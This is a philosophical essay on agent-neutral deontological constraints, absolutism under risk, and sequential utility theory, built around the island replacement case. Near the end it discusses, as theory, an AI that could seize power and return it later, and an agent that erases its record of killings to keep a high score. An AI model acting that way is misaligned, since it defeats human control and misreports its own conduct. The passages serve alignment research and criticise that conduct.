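A stranger watching from a window kills no one, whatever Maria does. If we score the outcomes for the stranger as we did for Maria, the stranger counts one killing against five and should hope that she shoots the bystander. Kieran Setiya questioned this in *Must Consequentialists Kill?* (2018). He argued that, in general, when you should not harm one person in a way that benefits others, "you should not want others to do so either." Chappell quotes this in *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) and finds the argument convincing. Dougherty's *Agent-neutral deontology* (2011) had already argued that people who believe in constraints don't need principles that give each agent a special concern with their own acts.

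Chappell returns to the point in *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral* (2021), which rejects the view that Maria should prefer to refuse while everybody else should prefer that she kill. That view is awkward, because if the stranger were right to hope that she shoots, it is unclear why Maria should care so much about not doing it herself. But our reactions vary. Few people watching from the window would silently urge her on, yet someone who reads the next day that one person died instead of five may well be relieved, even after learning how it happened.

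Setiya defines consequentialism as the view that we should do whatever has the consequences we should prefer, where what we should prefer doesn't depend on which person we are. If everyone should prefer that Maria refuse, a consequentialist in this sense can tell her to refuse. Chappell objects in *Drawing the Consequentialism / Deontology Distinction* (2017) that the definition is both too strong and too weak. It does seem too weak, since it can include people who prefer five deaths to one simply because the one would involve breaking a rule, and hardly anyone would call them consequentialists.

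Setiya and Dougherty still need a score that everyone can share. *Consequentializing Constraints* describes their approach using promises. On this approach, everyone should aim to minimise the promises people break in order to prevent other broken promises, and should give this priority over minimising broken promises in general. Applied to killing, an ordinary murder scores $-k$ and a killing meant to prevent other killings scores $-K$, where $K$ is more than $5k$. Maria's killing then scores $-K$, which is worse than the $-5k$ for the gunmen's killings. The stranger agrees with this ranking, and so does Maria a week later.

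Cox and Hammerton (2021), in *Setiya on consequentialism and constraints*, argue that Setiya's proposal misses some features of constraints. We can change the case so that such a score fails. Suppose that five people are each about to kill somebody in a hopeless attempt to prevent other murders, and Maria can stop all five only by killing a bystander. Her killing scores $-K$ and theirs total $-5K$, so by this score she should kill. We could add a third, even worse kind of killing, done to prevent killings of the second kind, but the problem returns if five people are about to commit killings of the third kind. The score that depends on agent and time avoids this problem because it always applies the extra penalty to what Maria does now.

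*No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another difficulty. Suppose Maria has already shot the bystander, and we don't yet know whether this will stop the gunmen. We should all want it to work, because otherwise there will be five more murders. The post claims that this preference should be stronger than our preference against a single ordinary murder, and that believers in robust constraints can't accept this.

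The conflict appears when we add a third outcome, in which Maria kills the bystander but the gunmen still kill the five. If we should prefer Maria's refusal to a successful killing, and strongly prefer a successful killing to a failed one, then we should prefer her refusal to a failed killing even more strongly. But these last two outcomes differ only in whether Maria kills the bystander, since the gunmen kill five people in both. So her one killing has to count for more than five ordinary murders.

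Someone who uses the shared score can accept this, because that is what setting $K$ above $5k$ means. But then a killing that Maria commits reluctantly, to save five people, is more than five times as bad as one that a gunman commits for money. Defenders may answer that the numbers measure what we should prefer, not how wicked the killer is. It is still hard to see why we should prefer this, unless we have already decided that Maria must not kill and want everybody to agree with her. I find it more plausible that the stranger is permitted to hope Maria fires, even though she is not permitted to do so.

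### A one-in-a-million chance

With any finite penalty, Maria should kill the bystander if enough lives depend on it, and replacement is right if the successors are happy enough. Absolutists think no gain could justify killing an innocent person. Dreier's recipe can accommodate this view as long as Maria knows what will happen. She first compares outcomes by whether she kills anyone, and considers everything else only to break ties.

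Nearly everything people do carries some risk of killing somebody. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what an absolutist should say about acts that might be of the forbidden kind. Suppose that driving to the hospital carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian. If the ban covers any chance of killing, nobody may drive there, even to deliver a hundred injured people. If it applies only when death is certain, it never applies, because no act is certain to kill. Even a gun fired at someone can jam. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers both options and a third, which is to set a probability of killing above which no benefit can justify the act and below which a large enough benefit can.

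Any particular threshold seems arbitrary, but Jackson and Smith found a worse problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents their case like this. Two skiers are heading down separate slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You may kill somebody who is deliberately trying to kill others, but never somebody who doesn't realise what he is doing. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, and each skier independently has an 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

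$$1 - 0.92^2 = 0.1536,$$

or about 15 per cent, so you may not shoot both. We could avoid this by judging each shot separately. Then you may shoot both skiers with two bullets, but not with a single bullet that would go through both.

Huemer's version of the objection uses a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, then doing both is permissible. The "whether or not" condition is needed because you might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either of two wires, but set it off by cutting both. The skiers differ from the wires because shooting one doesn't change what happens if you shoot the other.

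An absolutist could reply that the risks add up, so shooting the first skier uses up most of the risk you may take. Huemer applies this to juries. Someone who has already voted to convict a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need better evidence at the next trial than a juror with no such history. If we also count the risks that other people take, each conviction anywhere in the country makes the next one harder to justify. Even if courts convicted only defendants with a one-in-10,000 chance of innocence, a million convictions would include about a hundred innocent people, so the system would be far over the threshold.

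Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm to the innocent, and allow harm that is foreseen but not intended. A bomber pilot may be unsure whether a raid on a military target will kill civilians, but fairly sure that he doesn't intend to kill any. This distinction permits many ordinary risks, including the drive to the hospital. It doesn't help with the skiers, because shooting them would certainly be intentional, and only their innocence is in doubt.

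Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest applying the threshold to each possible victim separately. You may then shoot both skiers with any number of bullets, because neither has more than an 8 per cent chance of being wrongly killed. Huemer replies with a case, again with a 10 per cent threshold, in which a soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more people than it killed.

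| What the soldier can do | Risk for each potential innocent victim | Expected number of innocent people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are either all civilians or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

On this view, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city. Huemer thinks this is absurd, and it's hard to disagree. The method forbids exposing anyone to a risk slightly above the threshold, but allows any number of certain deaths if chance selects the victims.

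In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) mentions another way out, which is to ignore very small chances of violating a duty. Each van driver can then ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing somebody. But if a company sends out a million vans, each with that risk, the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is about 63 per cent. The company's director can't ignore this, so it may be wrong for her to send out the vans even though it is permissible for each driver to go.

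Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If a killing that is certain to occur has weight $W$, a chance $p$ of it has weight $pW$. Suppose killing an innocent skier is as bad as letting $W$ people die. Shooting a skier with an 8 per cent chance of innocence to save ten people is then right if $0.08W$ is less than 10, that is, if $W$ is less than 125. Shooting both skiers doubles both the risk and the number of people saved, so the answer is the same with one bullet or two.

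The drawback is that Maria may kill the bystander to save more than $W$ people. Huemer doubts that any evidence favors an absolute ban over a very strong one, and I suspect that many people who say "never" aren't thinking of millions of lives. Michael Smith, who wrote the skiers paper with Jackson, has since argued for weighing as well. In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), he defends two moral principles that we have to balance against each other. One resembles a deontological principle and the other a consequentialist one, though he says the resemblance to familiar theories ends there.

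Absolutists can also use finite numbers if they cap the value of saving lives. In one example from the encyclopedia, no number of lives saved is worth more than 100 units, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No gain can then justify killing an innocent person for certain, but a large enough gain can justify a risk of just under 10 per cent. The problem is that additional lives must count for less and less as the number saved goes up. Suppose each avalanche threatens a million people, and saving the first million is worth 90 units. An 8 per cent chance of killing an innocent skier subtracts 80, so you may shoot one skier. Saving the second million adds at most 10 units, while the risk of shooting a second skier subtracts another 80. You therefore have to let the second million die, though they are in the same position as the people you saved.

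All these scores treat a risky act as a set of possible outcomes with probabilities attached, and some deontologists think this leaves something out. Suppose one person drives home sober and another drives home drunk, and neither hits anyone. The drunk driver may still have wronged the people he passed by showing reckless disregard for their lives. If so, the history we score has to include what he knew about the risk when he got into the car, as well as what happened on the road.

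## Two routes to the same end state: a small decision model

On the island, WAIT and KILL start with the same hundred residents and end with equally happy successors. Decision theorists and computer scientists have studied, in general terms, when an agent's preferences about whole courses of events reduce to something simpler, such as a number for each step or each state. Their results help identify which assumption leaves an agent with no reason to prefer waiting to killing.

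To turn the island into a model, we look at it only in years 0, 40 and 80, and describe it only by the date, the number of people and their level of well-being. It starts in state A, with the hundred residents. Under both WAIT and KILL, it is in state B at year 40 and state C at year 80, with a hundred people at level 9 each time. Under KEEP, it passes through state D to state E, with a hundred people at level 8. These are the possible transitions:

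| Transition | Act | Well-being along the way |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Wait for the residents to die, then settle the successors | 32,000 |
| A to B | Kill the residents and settle the successors at once | 36,000 |
| A to D | Let people at level 8 follow the residents | 32,000 |
| B to C | Carry on | 36,000 |
| D to E | Carry on | 32,000 |

The acts WAIT and KILL both lead from A to B, and they differ only in the first 40 years.

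### What counts as an outcome

The usual starting point is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from the 1940s about lotteries, which are gambles whose outcomes have known probabilities. It puts four conditions on an agent's preferences. First, the agent can compare any two lotteries. Second, its preferences are never circular. The third condition, continuity, is that if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is exactly as good as the second. Fourth, mixing the same extra lottery into two others, with the same probability, never changes which of the two is better. An agent meets these conditions if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

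The theorem leaves open what an outcome is. If outcomes are states of the island in year 80, WAIT and KILL both lead to C, so every utility function assigns them the same utility. If outcomes are whole histories, WAIT and KILL are different outcomes, and a utility function can rank either one higher by any margin. Someone who argues that preferring WAIT is irrational because both options lead to C is therefore assuming that outcomes are end states, which the theorem does not establish.

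Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that if histories are treated as outcomes without further conditions, every history has its own utility, and the agent may have to consult its entire past to decide what to do next. In state B, for example, it might want the successors to flourish if it had waited and to starve if it had killed. They consider three further conditions, each stronger than the last, and derive the form the utility function must take under each.

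### Memorylessness and additivity

Memorylessness is the condition that an agent can ignore how it got here when it compares what could happen next. If it prefers one continuation to another in state B, it must have that preference whatever happened before B. Let $t$ be a transition and $\tau$ the part of the history that follows it. Under memorylessness, the utility of the two together is

$$u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau),$$

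where $r(t)$ is a reward for the transition and $m(t)$ is a positive number that multiplies the value of everything afterwards.

The proof starts with a particular transition, such as the killing. Because the agent is memoryless, it ranks lotteries over continuations in the same order whether or not the killing comes first. Two utility functions for the same ranking can differ only in their zero and their unit, so putting the killing first can only shift the utility of every continuation by a fixed amount, $r$, and rescale it by a fixed factor, $m$. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) had earlier derived a similar formula from more axioms.

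With a multiplier, we can condemn KILL, which we can't do with the plain sum. Suppose happiness counts for less when it follows a massacre, so the killing has a multiplier of 0.8 and every other transition has 1. KILL then scores 36,000 + 0.8 × 36,000 = 64,800, which is less than WAIT's 68,000. Any multiplier below 8/9 has this effect. But the same multiplier gives a perverse result if the later years are bad. Suppose a plague will reduce everyone to level −9 from year 41, whatever the agent does. Those years would subtract 36,000 after waiting but only 28,800 after killing, so the massacre would make the later misery matter less. People who say that the killing taints what comes after it surely don't mean this.

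Additivity rules out such multipliers. Suppose two gambles each include the same chance of a history that begins with the killing. If we replace the killing in both with another route to the same state, an additive agent must still prefer the same gamble. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say this axiom is somewhat hard to interpret. They suggest checking one of its consequences, that the agent can optimise each undecided part of a history separately and ignore the parts already fixed.

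Two coin tosses show what additivity requires. In the first, heads brings the killing followed by the happy years from B to C, and tails brings nothing. In the second, heads brings the killing and nothing afterwards, and tails brings the happy years without the killing. Both tosses carry an even chance of the killing and an even chance of the happy years. They differ only in whether the two come together, and an additive agent is indifferent to that. If $r$ is the reward for the killing, $m$ its multiplier and $v$ the value of the happy years, then

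$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r + mv) = \tfrac{1}{2}r + \tfrac{1}{2}v,$$

so $m$ is 1. The same argument works for every transition that has anything of value after it, and the utility of a history is just the sum of its rewards.

Total utilitarianism belongs at this level, with the well-being along the way as the reward for each transition.

### Path-obliviousness

Path-obliviousness is the strongest of the three conditions. A path-oblivious agent doesn't change its ranking when we change where part of a lottery starts and how it unfolds, as long as the final states keep the same probabilities. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this suits chess and tennis, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics or figure skating, where competitors get marks for how they perform.

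A path-oblivious agent must rank WAIT and KILL as equally good. Suppose it thinks WAIT is at least as good as KILL. Both routes start in A and end in C, so swapping them in that comparison doesn't change the verdict, and the agent must also think KILL is at least as good as WAIT. The same argument applies if the agent starts out thinking KILL is at least as good as WAIT.

Since every route between the same two states has the same value, we can give each state a number. Start by setting $\varphi(A)$ to zero, and set $\varphi$ for any other state to the utility of any route from A to it. (This requires that every state can be reached from a single starting state.) The utility of a history is then

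$$u = \varphi(\text{end}) - \varphi(\text{start}).$$

WAIT and KILL both score $\varphi(C) - \varphi(A)$, so they tie whatever value we give $\varphi(C)$.

The commenter who worried in 2012 about overwriting simulated brains objected to any utilitarianism in which changing from state A to state B is worth $f(B) - f(A)$. Morality, the commenter said, is about transitions. This objection is right about path-oblivious preferences, but it doesn't apply to total utilitarianism. For a total utilitarian, the change from A to B is worth 32,000 if the agent waits and 36,000 if it kills, and $f(B) - f(A)$ can't equal both. A total utilitarian already scores transitions, and the commenter wanted some of them scored differently.

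### A price on each killing

The simplest change is to subtract a penalty $k$ for each killing. The reward for killing the residents falls to $36{,}000 - 100k$, and KILL as a whole scores $72{,}000 - 100k$. This is less than WAIT's 68,000 as soon as $k$ is more than 40. The score is still additive. (If killing one person could prevent other killings, the penalty would also have to depend on whose killing it is and when, as it did for Maria.)

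A penalty of 41 seems very small for a murder, and it is enough only because waiting costs so little. Suppose that waiting is impossible, perhaps because the successors' ship will pass the island once and never return. The choice is now between KEEP, at 800 units a year, and KILL, at 900 units a year minus the penalty. Over $H$ years,

$$\text{KILL} - \text{KEEP} = 100H - 100k,$$

so KILL scores higher over any horizon longer than $k$ years. With $k$ at 1,000, the residents are safe if the accounts run for nine centuries but not if they run for eleven. If the successors would live at level 20, the residents are safe for only 83 years. The agent pays the penalty once, whereas the gain comes in every year for as long as the happier population lasts.

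Discounting the future would cap the gain. If each year counts for 1 per cent less than the year before, a permanent gain of one unit a year totals 100 units, and any $k$ above 100 protects the residents over every horizon. But discounting treats people's happiness as less important because they live later, which has little to do with why the killing is wrong. The required penalty also rises to 1,200 if the successors would live at level 20.

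Somebody who wants the prohibition to be absolute has to give up one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, suppose that one outcome is so bad that any lottery with even a slight chance of it is worse than any lottery without it. No mixture of that outcome with a good one is then exactly as good as a middling one, so continuity fails. They prove that representing the agent's preferences then takes two numbers rather than one. The agent first compares the chances of avoiding the terrible outcome and considers expected utility only to break ties.

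This has an alarming side effect if we make killing the terrible outcome. All histories that contain it are equally bad, and nothing that follows it matters. An agent that has killed one islander would have no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. We can avoid this with a more general version of their result, in which each transition has a list of rewards in order of priority. Let the first reward subtract one for each killing and the second add up well-being:

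| | Killings, counted negatively | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 0 | 68,000 |
| KEEP | 0 | 64,000 |
| KILL | −100 | 72,000 |

WAIT now ranks first and KILL last, whatever the horizon or level of happiness. But the agent must also reduce even the tiniest risk of killing someone before it considers anything else, which is the same problem the absolutist has with driving to the hospital. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such priorities suit only objectives that we can't trade off against each other, and that such objectives may be less common in practice.

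Shakerinava and colleagues also compare this approach with one that limits risk and lets the agent do the best it can within the limit. On the island, that second approach can give grotesque results. Suppose the agent has to maximise expected well-being while keeping the expected number of killings to at most one half. Killing and replacing one resident yields 40 more units of well-being than WAIT, so the agent can do no better than toss a coin and kill one resident if it lands heads. They note that the best strategy under such a constraint may have to be random, whereas their ordering of priorities never requires randomness, given suitable discounting.

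### Writing the past into the state

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that when someone's preferences depend on the past, the state should include more of it. A reader had similarly asked, in reply to the complaint about $f(B) - f(A)$, whether A and B could include momentum as well as position. For example, a description of a ball at one instant can include its velocity, even though a photograph wouldn't show which way the ball is moving.

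For the island, we can add two running totals to the state: $W$, the well-being there has been so far, and $K$, the number of killings so far. Now give each state the score

$$\varphi = W - kK.$$

Both totals are zero at the start. At the end, $\varphi$ is 68,000 under WAIT and $72{,}000 - 100k$ under KILL, the same scores as with the penalty. So even a path-oblivious agent refuses to kill if $k$ is above 40. The argument for a tie no longer applies, because the two routes don't end in the same state.

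The trick works for any score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper about how to infer rewards, contains a general version in which each state encodes the whole sequence that led to it. Let $h$ be any score for sequences, and let the reward for each step be $h$ after the step minus $h$ before it. The rewards add up to $h(\text{end}) - h(\text{start})$ because the intermediate terms cancel. In such a model, two different histories that start in the same state never end in the same state, so path-obliviousness doesn't require them to have equal scores.

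If a state can include any fact about the past, then "only the end state matters" rules out nothing. But scoring an end state and scoring a history still require different information. A visitor who lands in year 80 can count the islanders and find out how happy they are, which is enough for the score we gave end states at the beginning. To work out $W - kK$, the visitor also has to know what somebody did 80 years earlier. It's clearer to keep the term "end state" for what is there at the end and to say that the other score depends on history.

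It also matters whether the score depends on the past itself or on a record of it. The post *Utility versus Reward function* compares scores for worlds with rewards for sequences of actions and observations. In the comments, a reader described almost exactly the island's problem: one world is better than another, but getting there means killing everyone and replacing them with happier people. The reader thought an agent might move to the better world and then erase its memory of how it got there. The answer was that utility can depend on the actual history of states rather than the agent's memory of it.

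If $K$ is a figure in a ledger, the agent can kill the residents, burn the ledger and score 72,000, but if $K$ is the actual number of killings, burning the ledger doesn't change the score. Another reply in the same discussion was that erasing its memory would appeal only to an agent that wanted to believe it was doing well, rather than to do well.

### How much of the past an agent has to remember

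Pitis describes a way to include only as much of the past as necessary. Two histories count as leading to the same state if they end in the same place and the agent has the same preferences about what to do next. By this test, an agent with a fixed penalty for each killing doesn't need to remember its past killings. Whether it has killed a hundred people or none, it should do the same thing in state B. It has to take the penalty into account only when deciding whether to kill. We need the running total $K$ only if we require the whole score to be calculated from the end state, which is a good reason to drop that requirement.

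Other preferences do require memory. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review a theorem about dividing an agent's possible strategies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. They report that any finite model of states and acts has some division for which no choice of rewards for single steps gives every acceptable strategy a higher total than every unacceptable one.

A governor visits a northern island and then a southern one, and decides on each whether to tax the inhabitants. Only fair strategies, which treat the islands alike, are acceptable. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the rewards for taxing and not taxing the north, and $s_1$ and $s_0$ the rewards for the south. The fair strategies score $n_1 + s_1$ and $n_0 + s_0$, and the unfair ones score $n_1 + s_0$ and $n_0 + s_1$. Both pairs have the same total, so the fair strategies can't both score higher than both unfair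 ones. They can if the governor's state on the southern island includes the northern decision, because the southern reward can then depend on whether the two decisions match.

An agent that keeps such a record can still make a plan that it is certain to reject later. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes an axiom, dynamic consistency, that rules this out. If the agent will prefer one continuation to another whatever happens in the next step, it must already prefer the plan with that continuation. The score under which Maria should not shoot the bystander violates this axiom. Its extra penalty applies only to what she does now, so if the gunmen won't strike until tomorrow, she should plan today to shoot the bystander in the morning, and then refuse when the morning comes.

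We can also score whole histories without requiring the score to break down into scores for each step. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) models each person who evaluates an AI system's behaviour as having an implicit score for entire trajectories, and doesn't assume that this score is a sum of rewards. Such a score could favour lives that improve over time.

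One poor way to record the past, proposed in another online discussion, is to record every birth and then subtract a point for each year in which a person who once lived is dead. By year 80 on the island, the residents have been dead for 80 years under KILL and 40 years under WAIT, so KILL loses 8,000 points and WAIT loses 4,000. The 4,000-point difference exactly cancels KILL's lead, and a slightly larger deduction per year would put WAIT first.

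A reader found the flaw within a couple of hours. Everyone eventually dies, and the charge continues forever after each death. A successor who lives for 80 years at level 9 adds 720 units, but the charge cancels them 720 years after the successor's death. From then on, the total is lower than if the successor had never been born. Over a long enough horizon, the charge therefore implies that nobody should have children. A single penalty for each killing avoids this result because it doesn't apply to natural deaths.

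### Can a score for histories explain too much?

If a score can depend on anything in a history, then for any behaviour there is a score that recommends it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this objection in 2018. If the history an agent produces has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, the agent has maximised its utility, even if it is a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses the same reasoning to conclude that any observed behaviour is consistent with having coherent preferences.

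Shah was criticizing the argument that a highly capable AI system will have coherent preferences and will therefore pursue goals in the world. Coherent preferences alone don't imply that a system will pursue such goals. One reply is that training rewards systems for getting results, so the systems people build will tend to care about results. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about which agents will exist, and anyone who makes this reply accepts Shah's point about the theorem.

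The objection matters for the island too. We found a score that ranks WAIT above KILL, but other scores rank KILL above WAIT or favour killing every third resident, and all of them satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Requiring additivity doesn't narrow the choice much either. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe, we can take any fixed rule for choosing an act in each state and set the reward to +1 for obeying it and −1 for breaking it. So the mathematics can describe a prohibition on killing, but it doesn't provide a reason to set $k$ above 40.

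A score rules out some patterns of choice if we decide on its form before looking at what the agent does. Suppose an agent claims to maximise well-being minus a fixed penalty $k$ for each killing. It waits when the successors would live at level 9, so $k$ is at least 40. It kills when they would live at level 20, where KILL leads WAIT by 480 units per resident before the penalty, so $k$ is at most 480. If it then waits when they would live at level 25, where KILL leads by 680, $k$ would have to be at least 680, so no value fits all three choices. We could still invent a score that fits them, but it wouldn't have the form the agent claimed.

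Steven Byrnes discusses Shah's point in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* with a restaurant example. A customer keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, and the swaps keep leading back to the first pizza. This looks self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza they end up with. But perhaps they don't care about pizza and just enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen. We can't tell from the swaps alone whether the customer is making a mistake.

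Byrnes still allows for preferences about future states, but he argues that an agent can care about other things as well, as people do. He imagines an AI that rates each plan on how well it fits two ideas: that there will ultimately be lots of paperclips, and that humans will remain in control. It then combines the two ratings, perhaps as a weighted average. Whether humans remain in control depends on what happens along the way as well as on the final state. An AI that cared only about whether humans were in control at the end could seize power now and hand it back much later. Similarly, an agent that cares only about whether the islanders are safe and happy in year 80 can kill everyone in year 0.

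This seems a good reply to anyone who thinks an agent has to choose between scoring results and scoring routes. Byrnes acknowledges that it has drawbacks. An AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than one that also cares about human control, just as an agent with no penalty for killing gets 4,000 more units from the island. He also thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future.

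One reader objected that the proposal was too abstract, and asked for a simple model with a mathematical definition of humans remaining in control. Killings are much easier to count than losses of control, so the island can serve as such a model for a rule against killing. It also shows a problem with combining the ratings in a weighted average, which puts only a finite penalty on losing human control. An AI that uses one will give up human control for enough paperclips, just as KILL overtakes KEEP once the horizon is longer than $k$ years. Byrnes allows for a more complicated way of combining the ratings. An order of priority would avoid this result, but the AI would then have to put the smallest risk to human control ahead of any number of paperclips.

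### Counting the preferences of beings who exist

The penalty $k$ comes from outside the theory of well-being. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has suggested a way to get a similar result from people's preferences. He would distinguish more sharply between killing someone and not creating them, for example by counting satisfied preferences only for beings who exist or will exist. If the residents don't want to die, killing them counts against KILL, even if happier people replace them. Unlike a fixed penalty, this gives more protection to people who care more about staying alive.

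Armstrong concedes that the patch has a bad result too, since it rewards creating beings who are very easy to satisfy and don't mind dying. On the island, an agent could wait for the residents to die naturally, then settle people who are content with almost anything and don't mind being killed. The agent could then kill and replace the whole population every year. Neither step would go against anyone's wishes. Armstrong adds that total and average utilitarianism have a similar fault, because they favour creating whatever scores highest, even if it isn't conscious or human.

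A reader who wanted to keep the patch was willing to stipulate that beings with varied, complex, human-like minds are better than unambitious ones. This would exclude the contented islanders, but the score would then depend on what sort of beings exist as well as on whether they get what they want.

The same reader worried more that if no newcomer's happiness can make up for a death, a person's own happiness may not make up for their own death either, and then nobody should be born. This dilemma is much like the one in Singer's moral ledger. A penalty that applies only to killings avoids it.

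The reader also described a two-step way round the patch. Suppose the island could support one more person, at level 1, without making anyone else worse off. Once this newcomer exists, their preferences count like everybody else's. The agent then kills a resident and gives the resident's share to the newcomer, who rises to level 10. Over 40 years the resident loses 320 units and the newcomer gains 360, so the agent will kill unless the resident's wish to live is worth more than 40 units. If the agent had killed the resident first and created the newcomer afterwards, the newcomer's happiness would not have counted in the decision to kill. Both routes begin with the same resident and end with the same newcomer at level 10. The patch treats them differently only because of the order of the birth and the killing, which makes no difference to the resident who dies.
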